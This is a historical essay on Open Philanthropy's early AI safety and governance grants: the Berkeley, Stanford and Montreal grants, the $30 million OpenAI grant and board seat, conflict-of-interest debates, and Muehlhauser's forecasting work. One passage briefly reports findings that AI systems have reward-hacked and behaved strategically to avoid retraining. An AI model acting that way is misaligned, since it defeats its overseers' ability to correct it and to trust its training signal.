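These relationship-based grants were a sensible response to the 2015 competition. Researchers would struggle to pass off old work as safety research through months of conversation with someone who understands the subject. But professors also learn from these conversations what the funder hopes to hear, and the approach favours people whom the staff already think worth talking to.

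Open Philanthropy also held a workshop where grantees and potential grantees gave talks about alignment. It supported workshops at machine learning conferences too, because researchers in that field publish mainly at conferences. Dewey reported that academics had been easier to interest than he expected, and he had become more optimistic about how much the money could achieve.

### The grants

The table lists the main grants for this work from 2016 to 2018.

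| Award date | Recipient | Sum | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, University of California, Berkeley | $5,555,550 | Five years | Launch of the centre under Stuart Russell |
| March 2017 | Percy Liang, Stanford | $25,000 | Not stated | Planning grant |
| May 2017 | Percy Liang, Stanford | $1,337,600 | Four years | Research by Liang and three graduate students |
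| May 2017 | Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | $2,400,000 | Four years | Research under Yoshua Bengio, Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup |
| July 2017 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $403,890 | Not stated | Support services for the Berkeley centre |
| October 2017 | University of California, Berkeley | $1,450,016 | Four years | AI safety research |
| May 2018 | First seven AI fellows | About $1,245,000 | Five years | Doctoral study |

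These grants totalled about $12.4 million. MIRI received $4.25 million from Open Philanthropy in the same period. About 60% of the $12.4 million funded work at Berkeley or in support of it, which is a high concentration for a programme that aimed to build a field.

Most of the Berkeley money went to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, announced on 29 August 2016. Russell had told Open Philanthropy that he would not announce such a centre without substantial new money. Open Philanthropy (2016) called him more focused on these risks than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. One likely topic for the centre was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's goal from their behaviour. This was close to the advisors' interest in reward learning, but Russell had a long record of his own and did not need them to suggest it.

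The centre could not easily hire people for technical and administrative work, because universities often find it hard to spend money flexibly. According to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* (2017), the initiative would supply that help, for example with websites and events. The October gifts, described in Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* (2017), paid for a separate project.

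The fellowship that Dewey had announced in his talk made its first awards in May 2018. He chose seven of more than 180 applicants, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018). The criteria were academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning, and an interest in making the long-term effects of AI a central part of one's research. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018) gives an estimated total of $1,135,000, since tuition and exchange rates could change.

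Only some of the fellows worked on the advisors' problems. Felix Berkenkamp, in Zurich, studied how robots can learn safely in uncertain surroundings, and the 2016 paper had cited his work on safe exploration. Ruth Fong, at Oxford, studied how to explain what happens inside neural networks. But Noam Brown had built the first program to beat top players at no-limit poker, and Jon Gauthier modelled how people acquire language. Open Philanthropy told the fellows to work out for themselves which research mattered most. It was relying on their judgment and could not expect to know for years whether this approach had worked.

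### Where the advisors' opinions counted

When it made the Berkeley grant, Open Philanthropy recorded a forecast so that it could later check its judgment, a good habit that few funders have. It gave a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one relevant technical advisor would think it had a reasonably good reputation in the field. But the advisors were a poor choice to judge the centre's reputation, and Open Philanthropy could have asked a dozen professors instead. Requiring only one favourable opinion also made the test easier. Open Philanthropy renewed the grant in January 2021 with $11,955,246 over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021). The renewal shows that the funder was satisfied, but not whether the forecast came true.

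The Montreal grant is the most revealing because the advisors and the grantee disagreed. The advisors spoke highly of Bengio's ability, reputation and goals, and told Open Philanthropy that many of the most talented machine learning researchers passed through his laboratory. Some also had reservations about his research plan. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that it was "not especially concerned" by this, since researchers in a new field should be expected to disagree. It gave Bengio all the money he said he could use, left him free to change his plans, and thought the grant would be worthwhile even if he did exactly what he had proposed.

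The advisors' doubts therefore did not cost Bengio any money in 2017, but they could have cost him some later. Open Philanthropy said it would probably renew the grant in 2020 if its advisors and others in the field thought the work was going well, and would probably not renew it if he spent half or more of the money on directions that Open Philanthropy did not find promising.

Advisors also influenced what students read. A later version of Open Philanthropy's list of research topics for fellowship applicants drew its examples from technical advisors at OpenAI, Google Brain and Stanford, and from other researchers interested in alignment. It grouped many of the topics under reward learning, reliability and interpretability (understanding how a trained model works inside). Open Philanthropy warned applicants that the papers it cited over-represented deep learning and authors it had talked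 to, and invited proposals on other subjects.

Dewey was an important channel for the advisors' views. In his talk he said that much of the research on human feedback was related to Christiano's concept of act-based agents, and that he was personally "really optimistic" about it. Like the system in Christiano's 2015 project, an act-based agent follows its operator's wishes step by step instead of pursuing a distant goal on its own. The idea had also lowered Dewey's estimate of the value of MIRI's work. He had good reasons for liking it, but he ran the programme, and Christiano was also one of the people he asked about everyone else's ideas.

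### Were the advisors promoting their own agenda?

It is easy to argue that the advisors favored their own kind of research. Four people who advised Open Philanthropy on AI safety wrote a research agenda, with comments from its staff, and the head of Open Philanthropy then presented that agenda as the kind of research it most wanted to support. Two months later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a smaller grant because of the advisors' low opinion of Agent Foundations. The advisors went on to suggest topics for doctoral students and to help judge how well professors were doing. Most of the university grant money went to Stanford and Berkeley, which two of them had given as their affiliations in 2016. The advisors need not have been cynical, because people usually believe in the research they have chosen to do. But the people with the strongest reasons to think the whole direction mistaken were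 at MIRI, whose work the advisors were also judging.

The alternative explanation is that hardly anyone else both took the risks seriously and knew how to build the systems. The evidence for this goes beyond the advisors' credentials. They published the agenda where any machine learning researcher could criticize it. Two of its authors came from outside the circle, and senior researchers at Google, including Peter Norvig, gave them detailed feedback. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) reported that some of the problems were already being added to OpenAI Gym, its collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. Christiano then publicly tested a version of his approach in an experiment that could have failed, and it did fail on some games.

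Open Philanthropy also funded work its advisors did not favour. It supported both MIRI and Bengio. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, a retrospective that Open Philanthropy published after February 2025, Berger and Oehlsen described the early grantees as disagreeing about both the nature of the risks and the best way to reduce them, and called this a strength. The grants to MIRI and Bengio support their account, although doubts about each grant might have ended it.

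Competence therefore explains the choice of direction better than the advisors' interests do. In 2016 a funder that expected transformative AI to come from deep learning, possibly within 20 years, would have been foolish to ignore the few safety researchers who used it. The advisors' interests matter more to how Open Philanthropy planned to check the results. At Berkeley and in Montreal it named the same advisors among its judges of success, although by 2018 or 2020 there would be far more people to ask, some of them trained with its own money. An outside panel would have cost very little compared with $12.4 million.

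The technical bet has had mixed results. Developers now routinely use human comparisons to train chatbots such as ChatGPT, so the advisors were right that the method would scale to important systems. Berger and Oehlsen did not assess the method by name, but they reported that current AI systems had shown reward hacking and had behaved strategically to avoid retraining, even in fairly simple settings. They added that researchers could now study real examples of systems exploiting the limits of human oversight, a weakness that the Pong and invisible-torque examples had pointed to in 2017. Berger and Oehlsen still listed scalable oversight, the problem that learning from comparisons was supposed to ease, as research worth funding.

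## The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced that it had recommended $30 million for OpenAI, where Christiano and Amodei were working on reward learning. OpenAI had started in December 2015 as a nonprofit to build safe AI and spread its benefits as widely and evenly as possible. Most of OpenAI's work at the time went into making AI more capable, while Open Philanthropy's earlier AI grants had mostly gone to people who studied the technology's risks.

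### The terms and the price

According to Open Philanthropy (2017), OpenAI approached it about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a larger grant of $10 million a year for three years in unrestricted general support. Karnofsky would also join OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee the laboratory's work on safety and governance.

Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for alignment research where there was promising work to do, for thorough analysis of future policy problems, and for high-quality basic research. He also hoped to improve OpenAI's connections with groups such as FHI. Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership".

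The sum was far larger than anything Open Philanthropy had spent on AI before. It was about four times the combined total of the grants to the 2015 competition, MIRI and Russell's centre at Berkeley, and 60 times the MIRI grant alone. Ben Hoffman (2017) calculated in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that it exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman knew the funder from working as a research analyst alongside Toner.

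Open Philanthropy expected readers to be surprised and gave several reasons for the grant's size, though it said that communicating its full thinking would be "prohibitively difficult". One was that OpenAI had other significant sources of money. Open Philanthropy usually hesitated to provide too much of any organisation's budget, but it was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's. Hoffman put that share at 3%, based on the $1 billion in pledges that OpenAI's founders had announced.

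The grant's real share of OpenAI's funding was much higher, because most of the pledged money never arrived. Fortune (2024), citing OpenAI's own account, reported that the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The second figure presumably includes Open Philanthropy's $30 million, which would make the grant more than a fifth of everything the nonprofit raised. According to figures a later critic cited, OpenAI spent about $32 million in 2017, so a $10 million instalment would have covered nearly a third of that year's costs.

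### The argument for a partnership

Open Philanthropy set out its reasons under several headings. Put in order, they make the following argument:

1. Reducing the risks of advanced AI is so important that a small chance of a very large effect justifies spending a lot.
2. Laboratories outside academia and government that openly aim to build transformative AI, lead the research and employ top researchers will probably be essential to safety. They can give safety researchers a good place to work, make the subject respectable, and shape policy discussions if transformative AI seems near.
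3. OpenAI and DeepMind fit this description best. Open Philanthropy based this judgment "in large part on the views of our technical advisors".
4. If transformative AI arrives within 20 years, work on its risks will matter more than it otherwise would, and OpenAI will probably have far more influence than organisations that work only on reducing risk.
5. It is very hard to plan for events more than ten years away, so a close relationship that helps Open Philanthropy understand and react to many possible situations is worth more than support for any one line of research.
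6. OpenAI's leaders share Open Philanthropy's values but start from different assumptions, so the two organisations can have useful discussions.
7. Open Philanthropy should therefore pay for a partnership with OpenAI.

The claim about OpenAI and DeepMind connects the general argument about leading laboratories to this grant. Two of the four technical advisors worked at one of these laboratories. Outsiders could check part of the claim, since both laboratories had announced their ambitions and published their research. Google Brain, where Amodei and Olah had worked the year before, was probably left off the list because it did not openly aim at transformative AI. DeepMind belonged to Google, so a charity had no realistic way to join its board, which left OpenAI as the only option.

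Open Philanthropy thought a third laboratory, Vicarious, might also qualify, but said Vicarious published too little for it to be confident. Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation supplied the grant money, later wrote that he had seen many rounds of fundraising at Vicarious as a member of its board. Open Philanthropy may therefore have had a better source on Vicarious than its explanation suggested, although Moskovitz gave no dates and a director cannot freely share what he learns.

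The advisors were right about OpenAI's importance. It later released ChatGPT, and by May 2026 it was worth $852 billion, according to KTVU's *Live updates* on a trial over its origins.

Even so, the conclusion needs two further premises that Open Philanthropy did not defend. One is that a single director can change what a laboratory does. Open Philanthropy listed what Karnofsky would argue for, but did not estimate how often he would succeed or say what he could do if the other directors disagreed. The other is that the good done by the partnership would outweigh any harm the money did by speeding up AI. Open Philanthropy wrote only that it expected progress in AI to be positive overall, with some risks. It knew of the concern about speeding up AI because Christiano had raised it in his 2015 interview.

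OpenAI had also launched with an emphasis on distributing AI broadly, which Open Philanthropy thought might be a mistake if some breakthroughs had to stay secure to prevent accidents or misuse. By 2017 it knew of no clear remaining disagreement, but expected that others might arise. It thought shared values favoured the grant because they made cooperation easier, and that different assumptions also favoured it because they made discussion more productive. These views were consistent, and close to the standard Karnofsky had set for advisors in 2016, but they meant that either agreement or disagreement with OpenAI's leaders could support the grant.

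### The disclosure and what the ties could bias

In a two-sentence relationship disclosure, Open Philanthropy said that Amodei and Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also said that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy changed its policy on such disclosures within months, and Vipul Naik, who followed its grants closely, was writing about the change by 30 August.

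Open Philanthropy disclosed the ties clearly, but it did not name the person who investigated the grant or say whether Karnofsky, Amodei or Christiano had stepped back from any part of the decision. It said it had visited OpenAI and consulted its technical advisors, safety organisations and other AI laboratories. In its case for the grant, it described "informal relationships" between the two staffs as an advantage because they would help communication.

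These ties could have given Open Philanthropy too favourable a picture of OpenAI, even if Amodei and Christiano were honest. The two knew the laboratory's talent, plans and attitude to safety far better than an outsider could. But people usually think well of a place they have chosen to work, and both stood to benefit if their employer had more money and a sympathetic director. The other laboratories Open Philanthropy consulted could have corrected this picture, though they competed with OpenAI and had biases of their own.

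Karnofsky's estimate of his own influence was harder to check. His friendships inside the laboratory would make it easier for him to learn what was happening and to be heard, but they could also make him overconfident. A director sometimes has to oppose management, and Karnofsky would have found that harder at a laboratory that employed two of his housemates, one of them his future brother-in-law.

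The size of the grant was the part of the decision most open to bias, because Karnofsky had little personal reason to bargain with his friends' employer. Open Philanthropy explained why the grant should be large, but not why it should be $30 million rather than, say, $10 million. OpenAI had first asked for money for safety research, and a smaller grant might have bought the same board seat. Moskovitz later recalled that Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, had been relaxed about whether Open Philanthropy took part.

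Other parts of the argument were fairly safe from this kind of bias. Open Philanthropy already accepted a low chance of success in other fields when the potential benefit was large. The reasons for wanting a relationship with a leading laboratory applied to DeepMind as much as to OpenAI, and anyone could confirm that OpenAI was doing advanced research and had wealthy backers. The ties also did not affect whether OpenAI later became important.

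Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum later argued that the arrangement damaged trust whether or not it had influenced anyone, and that funders should avoid even the appearance of impropriety. One critic pointed out that both Amodei siblings became vice presidents at OpenAI after the grant. But Daniela Amodei did not join until after 2017, and nothing suggests that anyone had planned her appointment when Open Philanthropy approved the grant.

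Some forum users replied that the stated reasons for the grant were sensible and that they trusted Karnofsky. One asked whether the arrangement still looked suspicious in hindsight. The critic answered that nobody's judgment could be trusted under such a strong conflict of interest when reasonable people could decide either way. The critic's argument is better, because even an honest person can be biased, and hindsight cannot show how carefully Karnofsky weighed the decision.

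Open Philanthropy could have reduced the problem by relying on Steinhardt and Olah for technical advice about OpenAI and giving the board seat to another member of staff. It had published outside reviews of MIRI's papers but published none for this far larger grant. A partnership is harder to review than a mathematical paper, but someone with experience of nonprofit boards and no ties to OpenAI could have advised on what one seat is usually worth.

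### Did Open Philanthropy pay with its reputation?

Hoffman objected that Open Philanthropy was giving up more than money for the seat. If $30 million meant little to OpenAI, he reasoned, then OpenAI must have wanted something else, most obviously public support from the leading funder of AI safety. He expected donors to read the grant as an endorsement within a year or so, and to see a consensus if Open Philanthropy also funded most of the other safety organisations and did not openly criticise OpenAI. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, he also argued that OpenAI drew attention and money away from groups such as MIRI and FHI by presenting short-term work on AI capabilities as a route to safe superintelligence.

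Readers of Hoffman's blog replied that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so it didn't need Open Philanthropy's approval. One suggested that the grant might be a three-year trial of the relationship, and noted that pledges are not money in the bank, so $30 million could matter a great deal to OpenAI. Hoffman answered that in that case the grant was doing direct harm, by substantially enlarging an organisation that he believed was increasing the risk. If the money didn't matter, he argued, Open Philanthropy was instead lending OpenAI its reputation.

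Both halves of Hoffman's argument depend on his belief that OpenAI was making AI more dangerous. If the laboratory was going to lead the field anyway, a funder could reasonably accept either downside to gain a voice there. Hoffman had a stronger case for treating the grant as an endorsement. Open Philanthropy had chosen the size of its 2016 grant to MIRI partly to signal its attitude, so readers could reasonably interpret the $30 million in the same way.

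### Did the money speed up AI?

Moskovitz addressed whether the grant had sped up OpenAI after a user of the Effective Altruism Forum asked what Open Philanthropy had done with its influence on OpenAI's board. He looked back at messages from around 2016, talked to Karnofsky, and concluded that there was effectively no chance OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. He thought that without it, OpenAI would most likely have raised its next money and created its for-profit company earlier than it did, in 2019, or that its other early donors might have given more.

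An anonymous user replied that critics usually imagined OpenAI progressing more slowly, because it had less money or had to accept worse terms from investors, rather than not existing at all. The user also thought a board seat was a lot to give away if OpenAI had easier ways to raise money. Moskovitz answered that young organisations routinely give seats to their major backers and that Altman had offered the opportunity without pressure. He hoped the grant had slowed AI down and was "quite skeptical" that it had sped AI up.

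Another user compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a very impressive model, so more money buys more draws. Moskovitz called this a bad analogy because OpenAI could survive without a spectacular result as long as it persuaded someone to give it another $30 million when its money ran out.

The disagreement is easier to see with numbers. Fortune's figures imply that the nonprofit raised roughly $135 million with the grant and would have raised $105 million without it, if nobody had replaced the money. With the forum user's odds, the chance of at least one very impressive model is

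1 − 0.99¹⁰⁵ ≈ 65% without the grant, and 1 − 0.99¹³⁵ ≈ 74% with it.

Anyone who thinks faster progress is dangerous would consider a gain of nine percentage points a serious harm. If OpenAI could have drawn on the full $1 billion in pledges, the chance would have been almost 100% with or without the grant. The odds are invented, so the calculation shows only that the answer depends on how easily OpenAI could have replaced the money.

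The evidence on that point is mixed. Moskovitz mentioned the pledges from the original funders, including Musk, who had promised in an early email to cover whatever nobody else provided. But OpenAI (2024) stated, during its legal fight with Musk, that in September 2017 it had rejected his demand for control of a planned for-profit company. After that his promise was worth little. The same account also supports Moskovitz. OpenAI said it had realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing power, and had agreed by the summer that a for-profit company was the next step, so it was going to look for investors with or without Open Philanthropy.

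Moskovitz was therefore probably right that others would have replaced much of the money, but he had no good reason to assume that the grant had no effect on speed. He was also not a neutral judge, because the money came from him. Another forum user thought the money mattered much less than the people from the effective altruism community who went to work at OpenAI, and guessed that they had shortened the time to advanced AI by six months to three years. He added that most of them had not joined because of the grant. If this user was right, Hoffman's worry about endorsement was more serious than the worry about money.

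### What did the seat achieve?

Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant informally each year and more deeply after three years. It intended to ask whether the partnership had concretely changed OpenAI's activities, and whether OpenAI still seemed to be a leading laboratory whose leaders agreed with Open Philanthropy on the main risks. It had published a forecast to check itself against for the Berkeley centre, but it did not do so for OpenAI. It does not appear to have published the results of any review, which is why forum users were still asking about the board seat years later.

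Moskovitz told them that legal reasons might limit what Open Philanthropy could share, and that one director's influence is hard to isolate. He said in general terms that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. Another user remembered a member of Open Philanthropy's staff saying that the board seat had led to good changes she was not free to describe, a secondhand account that outsiders cannot check.

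Karnofsky gave his own view in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *History's most important century*, while he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. He accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, and that this is bad if nothing else changes. But he did not accept that OpenAI was a negative force, saying it had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He said much of the grant's purpose had been to let Open Philanthropy take part in OpenAI's early decisions, and that this had brought benefits. The transcript that forum users quoted garbles his overall verdict on the grant, but he defends the grant in the surrounding remarks.

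A director can fairly keep board meetings confidential, but that does not explain why Open Philanthropy did not give general answers to the questions it had set itself, or say which of OpenAI's public policies it thought Karnofsky had helped to bring about. The partnership was the main justification for the grant, so without this information outsiders have been unable to judge whether the grant achieved its purpose.

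### From Karnofsky to Toner

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had helped to start the rival laboratory Anthropic. Toner, who had moved from Open Philanthropy to Georgetown to work on AI policy, joined the board the same year. Forum users guessed, plausibly, that Karnofsky had recommended her. But it is misleading to call hers "Open Philanthropy's seat", because the terms Open Philanthropy published in 2017 named Karnofsky as the director and did not mention a successor, and the three years of funding had already ended.

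The board had gained power in the meantime, because the nonprofit's directors kept control of the for-profit company that OpenAI created in 2019. The directors of what had been a research charity now oversaw a fast-growing business.

On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Toner and McCauley left the board.

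The fullest public accounts of Altman's removal came in spring 2026, when Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit reached trial. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported in The Verge that Toner traced the removal to a conversation in which Sutskever raised serious concerns about Altman. She testified that the cause was a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour, not any single act. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. By these accounts, the initiative came from inside OpenAI, which counts against the popular idea that effective altruists on the board plotted the removal.

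There had also been a dispute over Toner. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* described testimony that Altman had misled another director by claiming that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, after Toner published a paper that implied some criticism of OpenAI. A person familiar with his view had earlier said that Altman admitted handling the attempt to remove a director clumsily but denied trying to manipulate the board.

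Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Toner, Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, to attack Altman's credibility. The advisory jury sided with Altman, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Musk had sued over OpenAI's nonprofit mission, so the verdict did not settle whether the directors had been right to remove Altman.

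Critics of the 2017 grant say Altman's return proves the board seat was worth little. Its defenders answer that many observers thought he might not return, and that if he hadn't, nobody would have called the board weak. Both sides give the grant too much credit for the vote of a director who joined after it ended.

Toner's testimony about ordinary board business bears more directly on what Open Philanthropy had hoped to gain from the grant. According to Robertson and Lopatto, she told the court that she learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reported that she described this as part of a wider pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had expected a close relationship with OpenAI to help it understand the field and respond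 to sudden developments. Karnofsky had weekly visits and two advisors on OpenAI's staff to keep him informed, and a director without them could miss a launch as important as ChatGPT's.

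## Luke Muehlhauser, Helen Toner and the turn to AI policy

Open Philanthropy wanted government officials to understand advanced AI well enough to make good decisions about it, because governments can set rules for every AI company, while a board seat gives a funder a voice in only one. Its four technical advisors were machine learning researchers, so it had to look elsewhere for people who understood government. Luke Muehlhauser and Helen Toner, who had both started as research analysts at GiveWell, did much of the policy work.

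### Why policy was harder than technical research

By 2017, Dewey had found that AI strategy didn't fit within any one academic discipline. A strategist would need to know geopolitics, the history of technology policy, earlier thinking about AI risk, and enough machine learning to understand developers' forecasts, and universities teach these subjects in separate departments. Technical safety researchers could be recruited from machine learning departments, but Dewey admitted that for strategy, Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how to build this field". It was supporting FHI, talking to government groups, think tanks and companies, and making a few trial grants to see who did good work.

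In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, a 2020 Open Philanthropy post, Muehlhauser later described a second difficulty, which he called "sign uncertainty". He often could not tell whether achieving a policy goal would do good or harm. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might hand the lead to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might ease political conflict by making everyone richer, or it might leave too little time to prepare.

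Muehlhauser used two imaginary grants of $1 million to show how a risk of harm reduces a grant's expected benefit. One has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so its expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit per $25,000. The other has the same chance of success but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, or one unit per $50,000. Open Philanthropy could accept many grants that achieved nothing because it counted on a few large successes to make up for them, but harmful grants cancel out some of that success. He met this problem more often in governance than in technical alignment, so he favoured research into which goals were worth pursuing, training for people entering the field, and better advice for governments.

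### What Muehlhauser learned about forecasts

The urgency of this work depended partly on when very capable AI would arrive. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) reviewed the evidence on "high-level machine intelligence", a system that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. He suggested a more exact test, in which the machine would have to match the median worker in 95% of the occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. Few forecasters had defined their target so carefully, which made their dates hard to compare.

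Muehlhauser did not search the literature, because he had followed this small field since 2011 and thought he knew the best work. He relied heavily on Katja Grace and Paul Christiano at AI Impacts. This was efficient, but it meant a former director of MIRI was drawing on a project based at MIRI and on one of Open Philanthropy's own advisors.

Muehlhauser found only one expert survey whose respondents were chosen by a sound method and were mainly AI scientists. It was sent to the 100 most cited living AI scientists, and the median respondent gave a 50% chance of such a machine by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070. He gave very little weight to another common method, which estimates how much computation the brain performs and projects when computers will match it at a reasonable price. Estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude, and most of the AI scientists he had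 spoken to expected software to be the main obstacle. He also noticed that when he changed someone's mind about one part of their argument, their predicted date rarely changed, and he suspected that his own forecasts might be no better founded.

His answer to the question in his title was "Very little." He gave a 70% probability that the machine would arrive between 10 and 120 years later, and called even that estimate unstable. He also confidently predicted that it would not arrive within ten years. The two statements fit together awkwardly, because splitting the remaining 30% evenly between earlier and later dates would leave a 15% chance of arrival in the first ten years. The prediction was right, since no machine yet does 95% of occupations, many of which are manual.

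In a companion report, last updated in September 2016, Muehlhauser asked whether the failures of past AI forecasts should make people discount new ones. He read or skimmed several histories of the field and traced famous predictions to their original sources. Excitement about human-level machines had peaked between 1956 and 1973, but he concluded that later writers had exaggerated it. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within 20 years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, as promising a machine of average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the reporter had also got Alan Turing's first name wrong. In a 1972 survey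 of 67 computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, while 42% thought they would take more than 50.

Muehlhauser recognized that a narrow network could bias evidence, including data gathered with MIRI, his former employer. Of the 65 published forecasts in his collection, 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer had questioned in 2011 and 2012. Contractors working with MIRI had assembled the collection, and MIRI had created the website that published most of the interviews. Muehlhauser thought that if people from the machine learning community had done the search, they might have found quite different forecasts, and he warned against drawing strong conclusions from the pattern in the ones he had.

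He learned a similar lesson from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked the AI methods of the 1960s in a 1965 report. Muehlhauser had expected little from a critic who had written his dissertation on Heidegger, but he found the report's criticisms largely correct, and found that AI researchers had mostly ignored or misrepresented them. He admitted that he might also have dismissed Dreyfus at the time. Open Philanthropy could have taken this as a reason to seek out outsiders who lacked the usual credentials, even when the experts they criticized were confident.

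Muehlhauser later reported in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that it was hard to learn much from old forecasts because they were too vague to check and rarely stated how confident the forecasters were. Open Philanthropy avoided both problems that year when it commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had definite answers (Prieto, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, 2023), which gave Open Philanthropy a record of forecasts by people outside its staff that it could score.

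### Reasoning transparency and its limits

On 1 December 2017 Open Philanthropy published a guide by Muehlhauser (2017) to what he called reasoning transparency. He wanted readers to be able to judge how much a report should change their minds. His main advice to writers was to open with a summary linked to the supporting sections, to show which considerations matter most, and to state how confident they are in each major claim and whether that confidence comes from a careful reading of several studies, a quick skim, an expert's opinion, an intuition or something else.

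One of his examples comes from his own report on behavioural treatments for insomnia, where he wrote that he had found about 70 systematic reviews (studies that collect and assess the existing research on a question) and that the list was fairly complete. In a footnote he added that he was 70% confident he had missed fewer than five, counting only reviews that had appeared online before October 2015 and covered at least five randomised trials. A reader who found ten more would know he had been wrong, whereas he could have defended "fairly complete" alone whatever the reader found.

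These habits can limit a small group's errors. A writer who must give a reason for every major claim is more likely to notice when the only reason is a friend's impression. Outsiders can also attack one weak step without guessing at the rest of the argument. When Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2021 about whether AI could cause explosive economic growth, the organisation published economists' reviews along with his replies to the sceptics.

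But the guide covers how to report an inquiry, after the writer has chosen the question, the reading and the people to consult. People who share a mistaken assumption may fail to flag it because they don't recognise it as an assumption. In a report on consciousness, Muehlhauser warned readers that he had held his four main assumptions before he started. He could warn them because he knew that philosophers disputed those assumptions.

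The guide also allows writers to say their reasoning would take too long to explain. As an example, it quotes Open Philanthropy's own statement that its view of the difficulty of building a safe AI agent "cannot be easily summarized" and came from reading and many informal conversations. This is more honest than inventing a tidy argument, but readers still cannot check the conversations. Muehlhauser accepted that some experts would speak frankly only anonymously. He also thought most analysts should not try to match the 125 endnotes in GiveWell's review of one malaria charity.

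The guide had less effect on grants than on research reports. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had already justified its largest AI grant, to OpenAI, partly by saying that its full thinking was too hard to communicate. It also stopped writing about most grants in depth by default, according to its post *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant*.

### Toner's route to Georgetown

While Muehlhauser wrote reports, Toner looked for people to fund. According to Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*, she investigated a gift of $1,536,222 in May 2017 that let the law professors Edward Parson and Richard Re hire two fellows for three years to study the governance of advanced AI. Two months earlier, Parson had received $776,095 to study the governance of climate engineering, according to Open Philanthropy's *UCLA — Climate Engineering Governance* (2017). No field of AI strategy existed,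 so it made sense to approach a scholar who already studied how governments might handle another risky technology.

After leaving Open Philanthropy, Toner lived in Beijing and studied the Chinese AI industry and research community as an affiliate of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which was part of FHI. She then joined the founding team of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service, as director of strategy and plans.

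In January 2019, Open Philanthropy awarded its first grant to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, $55 million over five years, with Muehlhauser as the investigator (Open Philanthropy, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*). This was almost twice the OpenAI grant and more than four times the $12.4 million that Open Philanthropy had given to the main university projects on technical safety between 2016 and 2018. Campus Technology's *Georgetown Announces AI-Focused Center* reported the center's launch in March 2019.

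Open Philanthropy argued that if AI kept advancing quickly, governments would face more demands to act, through regulation or large spending decisions. Nobody could foresee the details that would determine the right action, so it thought the best preparation was to make sure policymakers had good advisors. It thought national security officials in particular focused too much on having better technology than their rivals, a view it took from a report by Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, whose outreach it had funded. Superior technology does not prevent accidents, and a race to achieve it could make accidents more likely or tempt a government to strike first.

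Much of the case for supporting CSET depended on its director, Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy thought no one else combined government experience with concern about technological risk to the same degree, and it also liked his interest in cost-effective ways of doing good. It said it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

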